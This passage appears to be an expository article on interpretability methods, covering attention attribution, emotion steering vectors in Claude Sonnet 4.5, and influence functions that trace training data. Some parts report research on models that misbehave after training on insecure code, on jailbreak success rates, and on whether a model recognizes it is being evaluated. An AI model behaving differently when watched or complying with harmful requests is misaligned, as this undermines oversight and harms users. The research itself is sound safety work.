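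Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. When the model was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B but not to what made B correct. In Chinchilla, the layer-24 head supplied this kind of information through the queries of later heads. Circuit tracing freezes attention, which hides that path, so on this type of question it misses a step that ordinary patching had found two years earlier.

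Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. They write the vector at each position as a sum of features, so multiplying out the attention score divides it between pairs of features:

$$x_i^{\top} W x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; u_m^{\top} W u_n + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the query and key positions, $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $f_m(i)$ is the activation of feature $m$ at position $i$, and $u_m$ is that feature's direction.

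Kamath and colleagues' method works on scores before the softmax, so saturation can't shrink the attributions. But the attributions don't measure how much the attention weight would change if a contribution were removed. Suppose a token's score is 8, with 5 from one pair of features and 3 from another, and the other tokens have a combined score of 0. The weight is 0.9997. Removing the smaller contribution lowers it to 0.993, and removing the larger one lowers it to 0.95. Only removing both has a large effect, lowering the weight to 0.5. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain the competition between positions.

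To record which heads carry each connection, Kamath and colleagues decompose the residual stream at every layer and use gradients between neighbouring layers. Attributions through the MLPs were linear in the original graphs but are not with this method, so they may apply only to the exact prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a related approach, dividing attention scores among features and reporting how much of each score remains unexplained.

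Interventions supported the new attributions in several cases. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for aunts' and uncles' names in those heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted typical names for aunts. In the question about the war, moving a "correct answer" feature from one option to another changed the letter the model chose.

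The Aunt Sally experiment also revealed self-repair in a commercial model. The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get the effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that some of those other heads had been compensating for the change.

In another case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed where both groups attended and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". This test changed the attention weights, which the earlier tests had frozen. However, it covered only a few selected mechanisms and did not compare gradient estimates with real patching across all heads.

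### Interpretability on newer commercial models

Some more recent work on Anthropic's models doesn't depend on gradients. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with each emotion, averaged its activations over the stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. This gave one vector per emotion without using gradients.

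They tested the vectors by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. First they measured how active each vector was for 64 activities and how much the model preferred each activity. Then they added 35 of the vectors, one at a time, while the model read about half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' preference ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with the link between activation and preference measured before steering.

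This is strong evidence that the vectors influence the model's stated preferences. But steering made a large change, half the typical length of the activations at each layer where it was applied, and the researchers measured the effect directly. Their result is therefore not evidence that a gradient would have predicted the effect.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also shifted towards work whose value can be shown on measurable tasks with current models, as Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025. He cites as an influence Anthropic's interpretability work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes that it is being evaluated. For a team with this aim, a method that reliably changes or predicts behaviour can be more useful than a complete circuit. Anthropic's team also publishes early results, such as a method in *Circuits Updates* (2026)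 that averages sparse features over a turn of conversation, but asks readers to treat them like informal remarks at a lab meeting.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Gradients have reached larger models in a different role, which is estimating how training examples affect behaviour. Here the gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. If training on an example would push the weights in the same direction as training on a harmful answer, the example gets a high score. A basic score is the dot product of the two gradients, and influence functions add a correction for curvature:

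$$\text{influence} = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

Anthropic researchers applied influence functions to a 52-billion-parameter model in 2023. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) report in *Follow the Gradient* that a later method called LoRIF, which stores compressed gradients, extended this kind of attribution to 70 billion parameters. These results show that the calculation can run at that size, but not that the scores are right. Checking the scores directly requires removing training examples and training the model again.

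Saturation matters less here than in attribution patching, because training changes the weights in small steps. But errors can still build up over thousands of steps as the gradients change.

Reddy and colleagues tested a simplified version of LoRIF on a known effect, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 similar secure ones, scoring each by how closely its gradient matched those of harmful answers. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder models that had not been trained on the insecure code:

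| Model size | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.507 |
| 3B | 0.549 |
| 7B | 0.573 |
| 14B | 0.590 |
| 32B | 0.552 |

The signal gets stronger up to 14 billion parameters, then weakens at 32 billion. With 12,000 examples, the standard error of each AUC is only about 0.005, so random variation in the code examples is unlikely to explain the drop. The choice of harmful answers could matter more, since that set was small.

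Even so, the drop is poor evidence that gradients become less faithful with size. None of these models had learned from the insecure code, so there was no resulting bad behaviour to trace. Training on it raised the 32B model's AUC from 0.552 to 0.604 and that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.431 to 0.865. That gap between two model families is far larger than any difference in the table. The AUC also depended on the source of the harmful answers, falling to 0.247 when the trained Qwen model scored the examples against Mistral's answers instead of its own, which means that secure code usually scored higher.

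A second experiment did include retraining. Reddy and colleagues used gradients from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to score 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public training dataset, for similarity to unsafe answers. They removed the 20% that were most similar and trained other models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack got those models to comply with harmful requests. It also shows the rates for models trained on all the data and for models trained after a language model chose the 20% to remove.

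| Trained model | All data | Language model's choice removed | Gradient's choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The attack also succeeded less often in Llama 3.1 8B after the same filtering. This shows that scores from a small model can be useful for training a larger one, and that they reflect a causal effect of the data as a group. The result doesn't validate the score of any single example, and 8 billion parameters is far fewer than the 70 billion at which the calculation can run. Filtering more data didn't always help, since removing 40% left Llama 3.2 1B about as vulnerable as removing none.

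### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can repeat the Pythia experiments and extend them to 12 billion parameters, because the weights and training checkpoints are public. The filtered version of Tulu 3 is also public, so anyone who can afford to train a larger open model on it can check whether doing so makes the model safer.

They can also try circuit tracing on small open models. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* release has been used on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations. The library, *circuit-tracer*, can build the graphs and change features to test them. But it needs a trained transcoder for each model, and training one for a large model takes considerable compute.

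The claims about Chinchilla and Claude are harder to check. Anthropic publishes interactive graphs, so readers can disagree with how the researchers labelled or grouped features. But without the weights, they can't repeat an intervention or find out what would have happened in the Dallas example if attention had been free to change.

Attribution patching needs no transcoder, so outsiders could test it on a large open model. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, the same number as Chinchilla. Patching them all on one pair of multiple-choice prompts would take one forward pass per head, plus a few more to compute the gradient estimates for comparison. If the gradients missed heads like the one in layer 24 of Chinchilla, and the query-key fix recovered them, that would be direct evidence of softmax saturation in a model of this size.
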